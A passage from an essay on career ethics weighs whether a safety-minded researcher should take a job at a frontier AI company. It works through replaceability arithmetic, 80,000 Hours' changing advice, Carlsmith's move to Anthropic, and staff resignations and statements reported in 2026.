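The other charge is that safety staff make their employer look serious about safety. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that this appearance helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and market its products. Managers can also move a safety researcher to other work, which the researcher must then accept or leave the company. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.

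*The case in favour* is partly that a researcher inside a company can study models that nobody else has, with far more computing power, alongside the people who will decide what to do with the results. Safety policies can also spread from one company to others. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the example of Anthropic's policy of matching safeguards to a model's abilities, which seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year.

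The value of an offer also depends on who else would hold the post. A commenter replied to Ellen that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, the companies will hire people who are less skilled and less worried. The commenter argued that the company would still use its safety team for publicity, and that its staff would gradually adopt the views of a less careful workforce. The commenter would even take a job making models more capable, because managers may find it harder to dismiss a warning from an ordinary engineer than from someone hired to worry about safety.

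That last step is risky. Suppose a replacement in a model-training job would do 40 units of harm by speeding up development. Ruth would do 5 units of good by raising concerns that the replacement would ignore. If the two are equally good engineers, she does the same 40 units of harm and leaves things 5 units better. If she is 20 per cent better at the job, she does 8 extra units of harm and leaves things 3 units worse. 80,000 Hours makes the same point without numbers, arguing that an employer's offer is a sign that the person is better than the next candidate. It adds that these companies hire fast and pay a lot, so one more skilled person probably increases the total work they get done. The displaced engineer may also speed up a competitor.

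The argument is much stronger for a job whose main output is safety. In such a job, Ruth's skill and caution both improve the outcome, unless the company can easily turn her results into a better product. Protecting a model from theft has little effect on how capable the next model is. 80,000 Hours guesses that this work is useful however irresponsible the company is, but thinks the opposite about communications jobs.

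It is still unclear how often safety research backfires. Training AI with human feedback is a real case, and 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the whole field. But one famous case can't show how often this happens across hundreds of projects. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall, though it admits that people disagree strongly about which research does.

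*Several promising software engineers have asked me* is weaker on what insiders can achieve. It argues that a newcomer probably couldn't raise the alarm, because companies restrict sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower gets only one chance, and there may never be a single clear moment to speak. These are good reasons to doubt a plan that depends on whistleblowing, but they don't show that a security engineer's ordinary work is useless.

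80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs that advance AI capabilities. In June 2023 it wrote that advancing capabilities was probably harmful overall, though many junior jobs that did so would be harmless or even helpful. It warned readers against a short list of roles, such as marketing, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. Koehler (2024) introduced the revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* and explained that the following year's events had made 80,000 Hours more worried. In the revised page, 80,000 Hours warns against the great majority of jobs at these companies, including operations and human resources, unless the reader has great trust in the company's leadership. It still considers some safety, policy and security jobs there to be among the most valuable anywhere.

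In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) judges the company and the job separately. He left the funder to help design the written principles that Anthropic's model Claude is meant to follow. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but is less sure than he would like. He adds that this wouldn't settle whether to take the job, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

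This is the right way to divide the problem, since V is the value of one job, but the two questions aren't fully separate. If a safety team's reputation helps its company raise money, everyone who joins the team adds a little to the company's total effect. Carlsmith admits that his move may lead people to trust Anthropic too much, and he wrote his essay partly to explain how limited his endorsement is. He also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent, but he decided to join anyway.

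### Why replaceability doesn't excuse harm

Some people would take a harmful job for the salary or the experience and argue that somebody else would do the harm anyway. 80,000 Hours once used this replaceability argument as a partial defence of such jobs. In a 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd retreated from the argument and gave several reasons for rejecting it.

The arithmetic for useful jobs also applies to harmful ones, and even half of a large harm is still large. With u at 0.2 and g at 0.15, someone who takes a job that does 100 units of harm leaves the world 32 units worse off, before counting what the displaced candidate does. She would have to know that the employer had an equally good candidate waiting to bring that figure close to zero.

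Todd's moral reason doesn't depend on any estimate. Most ethical theories that don't judge actions purely by their results hold that it is wrong to harm someone even if another person is about to do the same. If a hitman is about to shoot a man, it would still be wrong for you to shoot the victim first. A harmful job can also damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to take similar jobs, and the formula leaves out these bad results.

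The moral reason is strongest when the harm is clear and the person does it directly. It is harder to apply to a safety researcher whose work might speed up AI by a few days but might also prevent a disaster. 80,000 Hours said in 2023 that it was hugely uncertain whether its own rules about harmful jobs covered work that advances AI. It noted that, on many moral views, failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one. Someone who accepts that can't avoid moral responsibility by refusing the job.

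### What staff said in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that his team constantly faced pressures "to set aside what matters most". He gave no concrete examples, according to El Observador's list of public departures, *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas*. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over its agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that surveillance without court oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had needed more deliberation.

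Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood but felt locked in a race. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". In his post, printed in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argues that anyone who accepts the race and tries to speed up alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option.

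The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises Coxon's complaint as that the safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it. He didn't claim that the work was fake. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and hadn't personally seen it compromise on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. His job was to make models more capable, which is work that 80,000 Hours already advised most people to avoid, so his departure is stronger evidence about that kind of job than about a post on a safety team.

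Several safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic agreed with Coxon about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He still thinks Anthropic is doing all it can, according to Euro.cz's *AI si zahrává s našimi životy, bez regulace může vyhubit lidstvo*. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said the most senior employees were the most worried. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

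So people who roughly agree about the risk made opposite choices. They seem to disagree about what one person can change from inside, and about whether a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Neither side is neutral, because people who think their work is harmful are more likely to leave, and those who stay may have a lot of money at stake. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, which makes it harder to suspect him of a financial motive, although he still holds shares in OpenAI.

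Resigning publicly can itself do good, but nobody can plan on it. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that a backlash against data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's message. Coxon needed no secret information to reach those readers, so a warning can spread widely without the senior access that a whistleblower would need according to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*. Staff can also press for change without leaving. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

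### Comparing an inside offer with an outside one

Suppose Ruth has offers from an independent evaluator and from a safety team at an AI company, and her counterfactual share would be 0.48 in both. She thinks the evaluator's job has a 90 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 80. She puts the chance of harm at the company at 30 per cent, and again assumes the harm would be as large as the good. To match the evaluator's job, the company's would have to do 200 units of good if it went well, because 200 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 80. Access to unreleased models might make the job that valuable if she used it for an experiment she couldn't run anywhere else, but hardly if she did routine engineering.

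Pay could reverse this result. If the company paid enough for her to go on donating 40,000 dollars a year, she would give up no donations by joining it, while at the evaluator she would lose donations worth 30 units. The company's job would then need to do only about 44 units of good to match the evaluator's. She should be suspicious of this argument because it favors the job that pays her more. It assumes that she would keep donating and that the good done by her donations can cancel out harm done by her work, which Todd's moral objection may rule out.

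Before accepting the company's offer, she could ask whether the team has ever delayed a release, how many of its members the company moved to product work in the past year, and what she would be free to say after leaving. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Carlsmith settled in advance what he could say publicly. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects as long as he speaks only for himself.

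She could also decide now what would make her leave. Carlsmith would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to go, and he tries to arrange his finances so that he could afford both to leave and to have his shares lose their value. 80,000 Hours used to suggest saving six to twelve months' living costs, which Ruth has already done. She might decide to resign if the company moves her to product work, or if it releases a model that her team has said it can't show to be safe.
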